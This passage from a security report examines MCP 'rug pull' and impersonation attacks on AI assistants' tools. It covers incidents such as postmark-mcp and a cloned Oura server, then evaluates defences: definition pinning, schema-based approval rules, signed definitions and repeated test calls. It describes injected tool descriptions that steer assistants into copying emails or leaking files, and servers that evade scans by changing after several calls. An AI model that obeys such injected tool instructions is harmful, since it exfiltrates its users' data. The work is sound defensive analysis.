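Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. When the researchers tested that version, any change to an entry, even a single added space, triggered a new approval request. Cursor's release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw.

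The fix protects the settings, but a server can change while its settings stay the same. The entry above doesn't specify a version of the converter, so `npx` could download a new release without any change to the file. An update like the one to `postmark-mcp` would not trigger the new request either.

There are no known attacks using MCPoison, a flaw in Cursor. The security company Tenable says nobody exploited it before it was disclosed, but that doesn't rule out later attacks on people who hadn't updated Cursor.

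### Fake servers with fake supporters

Other attackers publish a malicious copy of a useful server and make it look popular. *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (February 2026) describes a fake version of a server that gives assistants access to health data from the Oura Ring, a device that tracks sleep. Straiker, the security company that published the report, attributes the attack to SmartLoader, an established operation that had previously targeted people looking for pirated software.

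The attackers built up the copy's credibility over several months:

1. One GitHub account made a clean copy of the genuine project, and four more accounts copied that copy. This made the project appear to have attracted interest.
2. About a month later, a new account published a version that included malware. It listed the earlier accounts as contributors and left out the original author.
3. The attackers submitted this version to MCP Market, a public directory, where it appeared beside genuine servers.

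The visible source code matched the original, but the download contained an extra file with a disguised script. Running the script eventually installed StealC, a program that steals saved passwords, login sessions, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. MCP Market still listed the server when The Hacker News (2026) covered the case later that month.

Straiker describes all five supporting accounts as fake, but at least one may belong to a real person. An author on the blog of Glama, another MCP directory, has the same username. That person could have copied the project without knowing about the attack.

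The Oura clone was an impersonation rather than a rug pull, because the version that users found already contained the malware. So was a fake WaterCrawl server that Koi found on npm, whose publisher released five versions in one day, all malicious. The fake server was part of GlassWorm, a wider malware campaign that Security Boulevard's *An Evolving GlassWorm Malware is Making the Rounds of Code Repositories* (2026) covered in March.

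More recently, in November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two fake servers for users of the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. They began installing malware as soon as Claude, Cursor or another client started them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). An approval prompt before each tool call would not have helped, because the installation didn't require a tool call.

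Part of the malware interfered with the clipboard, which people often use to copy cryptocurrency payment addresses. Apiiro found that 23 wallets connected to the malware had received about $49,900 since February. That is stronger evidence of harm than a download count, but it doesn't show how much of the money came from people who had installed the two servers.

### Why one company counts five rug pulls and another counts none

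Waxell lists five incidents that it says prove the rug-pull pattern "works in production". Only one of them was a rug pull against real users as defined here:

| Incident on Waxell's list | What happened | Rug pull against real users? |
|---|---|---|
| MCPoison | Check Point demonstrated a flaw, and Cursor fixed it | No known attack |
| `postmark-mcp` | An update to a fake package began copying emails | Yes, for users who had installed a clean version |
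| Oura clone | Attackers published a fake server containing malware | No, it was malicious when users found it |
| Clawdbot | Unsafe default settings exposed more than 2,000 installations of an AI agent to the internet | No, nobody changed an approved tool |
| GitHub's server | Invariant showed that instructions in a public post could make an assistant leak private data | No, this was a demonstration and the tool stayed the same |

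Waxell describes the five as different kinds of failure. It also claims MCPoison confirmed that rug pulls were already happening in the wild, but Check Point's report doesn't support that. Charikov and colleagues describe only their own test.

PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, a page from another company that sells protection for MCP, reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting no publicly named victim of a rug pull in production as of 19 April 2026. It excludes `postmark-mcp` on the grounds that the package was already compromised when users first installed it. That is true of people who first installed it from 17 September, but not of those who updated from a clean version. PolicyLayer's own definition also includes changes in a tool's behaviour, and version 1.0.16 introduced such a change.

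PolicyLayer's narrower point about named victims still holds for the cases described here, including Deadbugz, which came after PolicyLayer's count. Malicious versions of real servers were publicly available, but the reports don't identify any person or company that lost data through one.

Entries in malware databases also need checking before they are counted as attacks. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* records a package whose name resembled that of the official server for Postgres, a database program. When installed, the package sent the computer's name and a few other details to an outside address. That address contained the word "canary", a common name for a test or warning system, so the publisher may have been running an experiment.

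Two other incidents from late 2026 are easy to confuse with rug pulls. In one, an attacker tampered with Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Open VSX, a public store for code-editor add-ons. Markovic (2026) reported in *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* that the extension then gave the attacker a way into developers' computers. The attacker changed part of the client rather than a tool connected to it, so this was not a rug pull.

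The other incident affected Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers manage their accounts through an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that an attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, which work like temporary passwords. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald's server was legitimate, and the attack needed neither a rug pull nor tool shadowing.

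### Why few known cases don't mean few attacks

An honest server operator can investigate a break-in and warn its customers, but after a rug pull the operator may be the attacker, and the user's own records may contain very little evidence.

The `postmark-mcp` server added the hidden recipient itself, so the client's log would show an ordinary call with the correct recipient. A user who kept only that log could have had every email copied to an outside address without finding anything unusual. Koi therefore advised users to search their email logs for that address.

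A changed tool definition can be just as hard to trace. After an attack like Deadbugz, a log might show that the assistant formatted some text and later read a file of login keys. To find out why, an investigator would need the definitions that the model received at the time. Fogel recommends saving client logs before cleaning an affected computer, then checking when the client refreshed its tool definitions and what the assistant did next.

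The known cases also depend on where researchers can look. Most involve packages on npm or code on GitHub, which security companies can download and scan. The operator of a remote server could steal data for a day and then restore the old code, leaving no malicious release to examine. Even a visible change may be impossible to interpret later, as with the 370 servers that moved to a new host under the same registry name.

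Monitoring may also have lagged behind the spread of MCP. Discussing the Postmark case, Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told ReversingLabs that logging and monitoring generally come after a new technology, and that security teams did not yet have the data to investigate these attacks. The small number of confirmed rug pulls is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, particularly on remote servers.

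## Does pinning an approved tool stop a rug pull?

Pinning a tool means recording what the user approved and then refusing or flagging anything different. It can stop a rug pull that changes something the client has recorded and can check again, such as the unit converter's description, input schema or installed package. It can't keep the code on someone else's server from changing, and few clients pin tool definitions.

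### What clients do when a tool changes

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026. They built a test server with a tool called `read_file` that changed mid-session. The new version kept the same name and description but dropped a sandbox restriction and accepted a `webhookUrl` argument. They ran four of the products against this server, read the source code of a fifth, and relied on documentation for the other three.

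| Product | Evidence | What happens when an approved tool's schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP developer kits for TypeScript and Python | Test and source code | The kit passes on the new definition without comparing it |
| Vercel AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications | Test and source code | Nothing by default; an optional check reports a change |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Test and source code | No warning unless the description has changed too |
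| VS Code | Source code | The approval stays, because it depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | The client fetches the new list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Unknown |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for approval again after a tool changed, and the documentation for the other two describes no such check. But three of the six are kits for building clients, and one is a scanner. Only VS Code and Claude Code are finished clients, and the researchers ran neither. Developers who use the kits must add this protection themselves if they want it.

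VS Code and Claude Code have both had many releases since the survey, but the gap seems to remain. The survey used VS Code 1.139.1, and Microsoft released 1.148 on 25 November. It used Claude Code 2.1.285, and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists 2.1.335 on 3 December. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes fetching the new tool list when a server announces a change, with no approval step. The additions in Anthropic's release notes from 30 October to 10 November don't include one. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to save an approval only if they intend to permit matching calls in future.

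Some clients check the settings that start a server. Since fixing the flaw that Charikov and colleagues found, Cursor has asked for approval again whenever these settings change. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* describes a similar prompt, although servers listed in a project folder can start without one if the user has already trusted the folder. Microsoft's example starts a package without specifying a version, so a new release could arrive with no change to the settings.

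In the Claude apps, users must largely watch for changes themselves. Anthropic's *Connector verification* warns that developers can change a connector's tools at any time, even if Anthropic has reviewed the connector. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* advises users to monitor changes in tool behaviour and to choose "Allow always" only for tools they trust to run unsupervised. Claude may keep an old tool list until it is refreshed, but someone other than the user may be able to refresh it. Wheelhouse, which offers a Claude connector, tells customers that it can usually refresh their list remotely.

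ChatGPT, which wasn't in the survey, comes closest to pinning. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when an administrator approves a server for a company's workspace, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs. Later changes have no effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them. On Enterprise and Edu plans, the administrator sees what has changed in each existing tool, and new tools stay off by default.

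Public ChatGPT plugins work in a similar way. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, describes changing one tool description after publication and finding that ChatGPT kept the old one even after a reinstallation. According to a reply, ChatGPT stores the reviewed definitions, so any change to a description or schema needs a new review. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, however, developers testing their own apps can refresh an app to load its new tools and descriptions.

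### How to pin a definition

Invariant Labs recommended pinning in its April 2025 warning. A client could pin the converter's definition as follows.

1. When the user approves the converter, the client writes its definition in a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no optional spaces.
2. The client computes a fingerprint with SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a number of fixed length, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter gives a completely different number, and there is no known practical way to create two texts with the same one.
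3. It stores the fingerprint and a full copy of the definition under the names of the server and the tool.
4. Whenever the server sends its tool list, the client computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the stored one. It does this before the model receives the list.
5. If the fingerprints differ, the client hides the tool from the model, refuses calls to it, and shows the user the difference.

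In the programming language Python, the first two steps take a few lines:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(definition):
    text = json.dumps(definition, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

Sorting the fields prevents some false alarms. A server might send the converter's name before its description today and after it tomorrow, which changes nothing for the model but would change an unsorted fingerprint. The code doesn't sort lists, though, so it would still raise a false alarm if the server reordered the schema's required arguments, `value`, `from` and `to`.

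The fingerprint shows only that something has changed, so the client needs the stored copy to show what. If the converter's next version accepted the `context` argument described earlier, the user might see this:

```diff
  "from": { "type": "string", "description": "Unit of the value, e.g. mile" },
  "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Unit wanted, e.g. kilometre" },
+ "context": { "type": "string", "description": "Optional. Surrounding text, used to tell apart units with the same name" }
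```

Only someone who reads the added line, not just the 64-character fingerprints, would have a reason to ask why a unit converter needs the surrounding text.

### Which fields the fingerprint covers

A fingerprint protects only the fields that go into it:

| Change to the converter | Description only | Name and input schema | Whole definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction in the tool's description | Detected | Missed | Detected |
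| New `context` argument | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Removal of the line that rejects unlisted arguments | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| New instruction in an argument's description | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Label changed to "read-only" | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Code that keeps a copy of each request | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The scanner mcp-scan fingerprinted only a tool's description. When Ameur and colleagues tested version 0.4.2, it gave no warning about a tool whose schema had widened while its description stayed the same. It also used MD5, an older function for which an attacker can construct two texts with the same fingerprint. This matters in a rug pull because the attacker may write both the harmless version and the malicious one. The scanner's developers removed pinning in version 0.4.6.

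ai-tool-guard's *MCP*, the documentation for a security library, describes the opposite choice. Its fingerprint combines the tool's name and schema and leaves out the description. It would catch the `context` argument but miss an instruction in the converter's main description to copy an extra recipient on every email.

Vercel's check covers a tool's description, input schema and title. It is off by default, so a developer has to turn it on. The application must also store the original fingerprints and decide how to respond to a change, according to a comment in the check's code, which the security company Socket displays. The check therefore protects users only if the developer of their client has done all of this.

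The documentation for FastMCP, a kit for building servers, suggests more fields that a fingerprint can include, such as the labels "read-only" and "destructive" if they affect how a client handles calls. Codex CLI, for example, skips its prompt for some tools labelled read-only. The documentation also shows publishers how to compare fingerprints between their own releases, which could alert an honest publisher to an accidental change before users receive it.

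### When the client compares

Comparing a tool's description with the pinned version may be too late if the model has already read the new description. In shadowing by description, the new text can redirect the next email even if the model never calls the converter.

In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a separate program that checks their company's tools at 04:00 each day. It stores a SHA-256 fingerprint of each approved tool and sends an alert if a tool has changed, appeared or disappeared. It detected both halves of a simulated rug pull. But if a tool's description changed at 05:00, the new text could influence the model for 23 hours before the next scan. The program also can't check five of their remote servers unattended, because they require a person to sign in.

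A separate scan can also receive a different tool list than the assistant does. The server in the Deadbugz campaign changed its definitions after a client's third tool call, so a scanner that only listed the tools would have kept receiving the harmless versions. A client that had stored the original definitions and compared every list it received against them would have caught the change when it fetched the new ones.

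The client must also keep a separate record for each account, because a server may legitimately offer different tools to users with different permissions. Otherwise, switching accounts could look like a rug pull.

### A tool that was harmful from the start

Pinning treats the first version as correct. If the converter's description already contains a malicious instruction when the user approves it, the client stores its fingerprint and accepts it every time. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their scan detects only changes made after the first approval.

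Pinning would not have caught the fake Oura and WaterCrawl servers, or `postmark-mcp` for anyone who first installed a malicious version. It could make matters worse if the publisher later fixed the tool, because the client would hold back the fix until the user approved it.

A harmful condition already in the code creates the same problem. If the converter is written to return false results from its fiftieth call onward, a pin made on the first day preserves that code. Someone therefore has to examine the first version before the client pins it. In ChatGPT workspaces an administrator does this, but an individual user who connects the converter has no such reviewer.

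### Pinning the package and its libraries

For a local server, the client or user can also pin the code. The Cursor settings shown earlier start the converter with the argument `unit-converter-mcp`, which leaves the version open. Adding a version number fixes the converter's own release:

```json
"command": "npx",
"args": ["unit-converter-mcp@1.4.0"]
```

The libraries inside the converter may still change at the next installation. Package managers solve this with a lockfile, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every package installed. npm writes one when a developer installs packages in a project folder. A user can install the converter in its own folder, keep the lockfile, and set the client to start that copy. If they later reinstall it with `npm ci`, npm uses the versions in the lockfile and stops if a package doesn't match its recorded fingerprint.

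Pinning the package would have protected `postmark-mcp` users who had installed a clean version. A fingerprint of the tool definition would not have helped them, because only the code changed. In the Deadbugz case, the server was remote, so users had no package to pin, but its tool definitions changed visibly, so a fingerprint would have detected the change.

Pinning a version also blocks security updates. One compromise is to wait before installing a new release. GitHub (2026) reported that VS Code now waits two hours before automatically installing newly published extension versions. This delay applies to editor extensions, not to MCP servers in general, and it helps only if someone detects the attack within those two hours. Koi reported the `postmark-mcp` attack about a week after the malicious release, so a two-hour delay would not have helped.

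### Pinning a remote address

For a remote server, the client can pin the network address. It would then detect if the converter's registry name led to a different host, as happened with 370 servers in Kraishan's census. But the operator can still change the code at the same address, and so can anyone who buys the publisher's domain name after it expires.

The pins therefore protect against different changes:

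| What the client pins | What it stops | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that start the server | A replaced command, as in MCPoison | The release that the command installs |
| Whole tool definition | New instructions, arguments or labels | The code behind the definition |
| Package and library versions | New code in the installed packages | Anything the code fetches while running |
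| Remote address | A move to another host | The code and owner at that address |

A client can combine these pins, but none of them prevents changes to the code on someone else's server. ChatGPT's snapshots have this limit. According to a reply in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, submitting an app locks its tool list, but all calls still go to the developer's live server. If the remote converter started storing every request, its tool list would still match ChatGPT's snapshot.

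A frozen definition can also mislead the model if the operator updates the code. The model may then rely on a default that no longer applies, as could happen with the `private` argument in Kim and Kang's GitHub tests. OpenAI warns that calls can fail when a live server no longer matches the snapshot, but a changed default might not cause an error.

### How many questions would pinning ask?

Ameur and colleagues used their sample of package releases to count how often different rules would have asked for approval again:

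| When the client asks again | Questions about existing tools |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| A schema change that might let the tool accept something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 |
| A schema change that might break old calls | 617 |

No one user would have received all these questions, since the sample covers 39 packages over 21 months. Pinning the whole definition would have produced an average of about 51 questions per package, compared with about 17 for SchemaCaps. The questions were unevenly distributed, with third-party packages accounting for 1,895 of the 2,004 and the official reference servers for the other 109.

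The counts also include a separate question for each changed tool. The sample contained 565 pairs of successive releases, so a client that grouped all the changes in an update into one question would have asked at most 565 questions, even with full pinning. Each question would then have covered more changes, which might make it harder to judge.

Updates also added 907 new tools, each of which would trigger a question under every rule. Including them raises the total to 2,911 questions for full pinning and 1,552 for SchemaCaps, so the reduction in questions with SchemaCaps falls from 68% to 47%.

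### Asking only when a tool gains power

The SchemaCaps rule lets an approval continue after an update only if the new schema adds no authority, as defined earlier. The rule treats every argument as carrying authority by default, so a publisher can't avoid a new approval request by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name.

When the converter changes, the client works through these checks:

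1. If the command that starts the server or the server's reported name has changed, it suspends the tool.
2. If the tool's labels now indicate more risk, for example because it is no longer read-only, it asks the user.
3. If the input schema is the same, it keeps the approval.
4. If the old schema has rules that connect one argument with another, it asks, because checking each argument separately could miss a new combination.
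5. Otherwise, it checks each argument and each place where the schema accepts unlisted arguments. It asks if any of them can now take a new value, or if the software can't decide.

The fourth check covers cases like a tool that requires either a file's `id` or its `full_path`. If an update drops that requirement, each argument still accepts the same values, but a call can now omit both, and the server then chooses the file.

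For the converter, adding the `context` argument would trigger a question. Removing the line that rejects unlisted arguments would also trigger one, so the two-step widening would be caught at its first step. If the publisher instead limited `from` to a fixed list of units, the client would accept the change silently. Some old calls might fail, but the tool would accept no new inputs.

Ameur and colleagues prove that a series of silent updates can't gradually add authority. If each update passes, then in the notation used earlier:

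π_K[Sₙ] ⊆ … ⊆ π_K[S₁] ⊆ π_K[S₀]

The final schema therefore adds nothing to the approved one, S₀. A program called Coq checked this proof. A rule that requires new approval only when an update might break old calls gives no such guarantee, because many updates could each add a little power without breaking anything.

The proof assumes that the software judges each individual update correctly, which the researchers could test but not prove. They generated 600 schema changes for which they could work out the exact answer, and 330 of these added authority. The version of the rule they had submitted for review silently accepted 27 of the 330. In 24 of those, the update had removed an argument that was required or had a default value, which left the choice to the server. The corrected rule accepted none of the 330, nor any of 333 in a second set. It also triggered a prompt for 123 (46%) of the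 270 changes in the first set that added no authority.

They then checked the 553 schema changes from real packages that the rule would have accepted silently. They generated 55,003 calls that the new schemas allowed and found none that the old schemas would have rejected. This supports the rule but doesn't prove that the software is always right.

In a staged attack, an update made it possible to send reports to an outside address, and a scripted agent obeyed an injected instruction to do so. Full pinning and SchemaCaps both stopped the attack, but a compatibility rule let it through. The researchers also applied the rules to six real updates that had widened a tool, including Desktop Commander's new `shell` argument. The compatibility rule would have silently accepted all six, while full pinning and SchemaCaps would have suspended the tool each time.

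A user could apply the rule without waiting for the client's maker to add it. The researchers built a program that runs between the client and a local server, hides suspended tools from the model and refuses calls to them. It added about half a millisecond to each call. Deciding whether to accept a changed tool usually took about 22 milliseconds but could take up to 10.5 seconds, and calls had to wait until the decision was made.

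### What the narrower rule lets through

SchemaCaps prompts users less often partly because it ignores text. It would accept a new description telling the assistant to copy an extra recipient on every email, because the converter's schema would still accept the same values. It would accept an instruction in an argument's description for the same reason. The rule therefore can't replace a check on descriptions, which are the easiest part of a tool to change.

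Adding such a check would remove much of the saving. A client that also asked about the 807 changes to only a description or title would ask roughly 1,450 questions in total, about a quarter fewer than full pinning. The total would be higher if it also asked about new descriptions that came with harmless schema changes.

The rule would miss new behaviour when the schema stays identical, and also when a change reduces the tool's options. For example, the converter could drop support for one unit and begin keeping copies of requests in the same release. Full pinning would at least prompt the user to approve that release, although the visible change would give them no reason to refuse.

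Ameur and colleagues compare their rule with the way browsers such as Chrome handle extensions. If an update adds a permission, the browser disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission, so users don't have to approve every bug fix.

The comparison is weaker for MCP because a browser also enforces permissions, so an extension without permission to read a website normally can't read it. An MCP tool's input schema limits only the arguments the assistant can send. If the converter runs locally, its code may be able to read the user's files even though no argument mentions files. Asking only about new permissions leaves a similar gap in browsers, because an extension can turn harmful within the permissions it already has.

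### Will users keep reading the questions?

The usual objection to pinning is that people who see many harmless changes learn to approve everything. Song and colleagues' user study supports this. Ameur and colleagues concede that even their 645 questions "still invite rubber-stamping". They didn't test how many of those questions users would find unnecessary.

The objection matters because a question protects only a user who sometimes refuses. Let v be the share of harmful changes that the client asks about, and q the chance that the user refuses one of them. Then:

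P(change gets through) = 1 − vq

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full pinning reveals 80% of harmful changes but asks so many questions that the user refuses only 30% of the changes it reveals. Then 76% of harmful changes get through. A more selective rule that reveals only 40% lets the same share through if the user refuses 60% of those. So we can't tell which rule protects people better just by counting the questions each one asks.

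One option is to have someone with more time and knowledge review changes, as in a ChatGPT workspace, where one administrator does this for everyone. But OpenAI doesn't alert administrators when a tool needs review, and users may get only an error. In *MCP App updates / notification*, a developer, Shay-NoodleSeed, complained that after an update the app "simply stops working" and many users assume it is broken. Administrators could also stop reading changes carefully if they had to review many connectors, though a single company would see far fewer changes than the title of PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* suggests, because that figure is an average across all the connectors it tracked.

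Another approach is to let software handle routine decisions. Cursor's Auto-review mode sends some tool calls to a second AI model, which can approve a call, redirect the agent or ask the user, according to codepipelines' *Cursor Adds Auto-Review Run Mode* (2026). But calls on the user's allowlist run immediately. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls* explains that users can add a single tool or a whole server to this list. Since the list works by name, a changed converter could stay on it and avoid review.

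ChatGPT users can also choose whether connected apps prompt them every time, before making changes, or only before important changes. Fewer prompts for ordinary calls might leave people more attentive when a tool's definition changes, but would also give them less protection from a tool whose code had changed without any visible sign.

A client could also ask the user fewer questions by continuing to use the old version. With a local converter, the user could keep working and review the update when convenient, but with a remote one, the client can only block the tool or accept the new definition.

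The client's default response to a changed tool matters most for people who don't read its messages, because the tool keeps working if they ignore an alert but stays off if the client has already blocked it. Alfred and Bob chose alerts because they would rather have too many warnings than quietly block a server. A business that depends on its mail server might reasonably agree, while someone who rarely uses a unit converter would lose little by blocking it.

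Pinning can help even when the user approves every change, provided the client keeps a dated copy of each version. After an attack like Deadbugz, those copies would give investigators the evidence that ordinary logs lack.

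## Can signatures and repeated testing show that a tool is still the same?

Pinning compares a tool with an earlier copy of itself. It doesn't show who published that copy, and it can't detect new code on someone else's server. Researchers have proposed digital signatures for the first problem and repeated test calls for the second.

### Signing each version of a tool

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher signs a text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text hasn't changed since. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), proposed in June 2025, applies this to tool definitions.

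1. The mail provider writes a definition of `send_email` that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. It signs the whole definition.
2. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
3. The first time the client receives the tool, it asks the user to approve it. It then stores the version number, the permissions and a fingerprint of the definition.
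4. If a later definition has a higher version number, the client asks again. It also asks if the number is the same but the fingerprint differs, and it records possible tampering.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of pinning, and the signature adds step 2. Suppose the converter's publisher offers a tool called `send_email` under the mail provider's name, with an extra instruction in the description. The publisher doesn't have the provider's private key, so the signature check fails and the client can hide or block the tool.

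An exact copy is harder to block. If the converter's publisher copies the provider's definition together with its signature, the check passes because the text is genuine. *ETDI* doesn't list the server's address among the contents of a signed definition, so the client would need another way to tie the definition to the provider's server.

A signature also doesn't show whether the publisher is acting honestly. The converter's publisher can sign a malicious description as easily as a harmless one. In the `postmark-mcp` case, a signature check could have shown users that the package didn't come from Postmark, if they had Postmark's key and expected a signature. But it wouldn't have stopped the developer from signing the malicious update with the same key as the clean versions. An attacker who steals a publisher's private key can also sign an update that passes every signature check.

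Someone must also confirm who owns each public key, or an impostor could supply their own key under the mail provider's name. *ETDI* suggests that client makers could ship the keys with their products, or that clients could get them from a trusted registry or a certificate system. In another version of the scheme, an identity provider issues a token for each version of a tool and can revoke it after a compromise. Users then depend on that provider to identify publishers correctly.

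A signed definition can include a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests and responses its underlying service supports. A change to the contract would then require a new version and a new approval. But the server's code can change without changing the contract, so the client could still miss the proposal's own example of a rug pull, in which a wallpaper tool's server code starts uploading financial documents while the version number stays the same.

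The researchers published a modified version of MCP's Python developer kit to show that the scheme is feasible, but they based their security analysis on the design and reported no measured success rates or delays. They acknowledge that the scheme needs broad adoption by publishers and clients. Metere wrote in June 2026 that public MCP servers published no attestations (signed statements about themselves), because they had no common standard to follow.

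### Attesting a server

Metere's own admission check covers the server as a whole. The server publishes a small signed document stating its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted". Before each call, the client checks that the signer is on its organisation's trusted list and may vouch for that level. Testing of an early version exposed the copying problem, so the signer can now also list the addresses where the document is valid.

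The client also keeps a fixed list of permitted tools for each server. If the converter's list contains only `convert_units`, the client refuses calls to a `send_email` tool that the converter adds later. This blocks one route to shadowing by name. Shadowing by description could still work, because the model receives the server's tool list and a new description of `convert_units` could redirect a call to the real mail server. Metere states that the scheme doesn't detect changes after admission and recommends a separate monitor for them.

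To test the check, Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents. The check refused them all, as the design predicts, since only an exact tool name can pass and the model had no trusted private key. The test shows that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't measure protection against an admitted server that turns malicious. In a live test with Google's Gmail server, the client had to rely on settings signed by Metere's company because Google publishes no such document.

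*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, a scheme in which companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains would run authorities that issue certificates to servers. A commercial publisher would prove control of its web domain, and an open-source developer would prove control of an account on a package registry such as npm. The certificate would name the server and its broad capabilities, such as whether it offers tools. Each message would also carry a code that lets the client detect alterations and repeated messages.

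| | ETDI | Metere's admission check | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature or certificate covers | Each version of a tool's definition | The server's identity and sensitivity level | The server's identity and broad capabilities |
| Who vouches for it | The publisher, if the client trusts its key | A signer that the user's organisation trusts | An authority run by a platform company |
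| Effect of a new description for `convert_units` | The client asks for approval again | The server's document stays valid | The certificate stays valid |
| Measured delay | None reported | None reported | Median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client has stored the certificate check |

AttestMCP adds little delay compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds a model typically takes to respond. In 847 attack scenarios, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 52.8% to 12.4%. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are all now old models.

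Certificates alone can't explain that improvement, because AttestMCP also restricts data flow between servers and labels prompts written by a server. The success rate of attacks that spread from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 8.7%. Maloyan and Namiot report the same 8.7% for a complete ban on data flow between servers, which reduced the share of tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. In that comparison, AttestMCP's default of asking the user about each flow left an attack success rate of 31.7%. The headline result may therefore reflect a stricter setting than most users would have. It also assumes that users read every prompt carefully.

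Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that a certified server can still send malicious content. Users who accept uncertified servers lose most of the benefit of certification, and many would have to accept them at first. Of the 127 server installation guides the researchers surveyed, 73% told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

### Comparing answers with a saved reference

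ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, tests what the tool does, regardless of who published it. When the user approves the converter, the software makes up to 512 test calls that fit its input schema and saves the answers. Later it repeats some or all of those calls and compares the new answers with the saved ones, after removing details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers.

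Each comparison gets a score from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones. If the software makes m test calls, with scores d₁ to dₘ, the average difference is:

D = (d₁ + … + dₘ) / m

The software accepts the converter if D ≤ s + ε. Here s is the tool's normal variation, measured by making the same calls twice at the start. The margin ε allows for the small number of tests:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

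Chen and colleagues set δ, the accepted chance of error, to 0.05. The margin is then 0.06 for 512 tests, 0.24 for 32, and 1.36 for one. Since D can't exceed 1, a tool with only one test always passes.

The software can score answers by how much of their content differs (partial scoring) or treat any difference as a complete mismatch (exact matching). Exact matching needs fewer tests to detect a change when a tool always gives the same answer to the same call. For example, a wrong conversion may change only one field of a long response, which has little effect on a partial score. Partial scoring works better for tools whose answers naturally vary.

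The saved answers can also expose an impostor that copies a genuine tool's description. In one test, Chen and colleagues placed each genuine tool among eight impostors with the same description but different behaviour. ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases, while methods that relied on descriptions did no better than chance (about 11%).

### Changes without a new version number

The eleven-week study by Chen and colleagues covered 59 tools on 16 published servers. The seven that changed their answers without a new version number fell into three groups:

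- Three weather tools returned new readings and forecasts, as they should.
- One tool that recommends Amazon documentation drifted further from its original answers until it reached the maximum score on day 55. The researchers attribute this to the documentation service it queries but didn't identify the cause.
- Three tools worded their error messages differently after the researchers reinstalled the servers, because the server versions didn't fix the version of one library.

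None of these changes was evidence of an attack. Chen and colleagues then applied the exact-matching check to the final set of answers, with at most 32 tests per tool. It refused three of the seven changed tools and accepted four. Three of the accepted tools had only one recorded test, so they couldn't fail. The fourth varied so much between calls that no difference could exceed its threshold. The check refused one other tool because of a timeout in the test software.

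In a separate experiment, the researchers measured protection against deliberate changes. An AI agent carried out 16 tasks using servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced each server with a malicious version that kept the same name and tool definitions but gave some wrong answers. They repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to identify the wrong answers.

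| Check | Calls with false answers | Tasks affected, out of 16 | Test calls made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 | 0 |
| Partial scoring, up to 512 tests per tool | 20 | 9 | 126,428 |
| Exact matching, up to 32 tests per tool | 22 | 8 | 8,412 |

The number of calls the researchers could verify varied between runs. Without a check, 6.3% of these calls had false answers, compared with 1.7% under partial scoring. Partial scoring also refused 102 calls. Neither method refused a genuine tool in this experiment. The benchmark's measure of task success was 100% with and without the attack, so it did not detect the agent's use of false figures.

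All the false answers that remained under exact matching came from two tools. One converted several quantities at once, but none of its seven different tests included a conversion that the malicious version had altered. The other calculated a property of a stored matrix. Its tests specified matrices that didn't exist, so the genuine and malicious versions returned the same error. Repeating these tests wouldn't have exposed either malicious version.

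The check can also reject legitimate updates. Chen and colleagues applied planned changes to 38 read-only tools. Using 512 tests for local tools and 96 for weather tools, the check rejected all 16 tools whose answers changed because of reworded error messages. It also rejected five of seven local tools whose answers had gained an extra field. It accepted changes that affected only formatting.

The same check often missed small malicious changes. When a local tool gave wrong answers to one input in 20, the check accepted it in 14 of 22 cases, because the average difference stayed below the margin of 0.06. A stricter partial-scoring rule, which the researchers added after seeing these results, caught all of these changes but also rejected every legitimate update that altered an answer. A client using that rule would have to ask the user about many ordinary updates, as it would with pinning.

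### Could a server recognise the tests?

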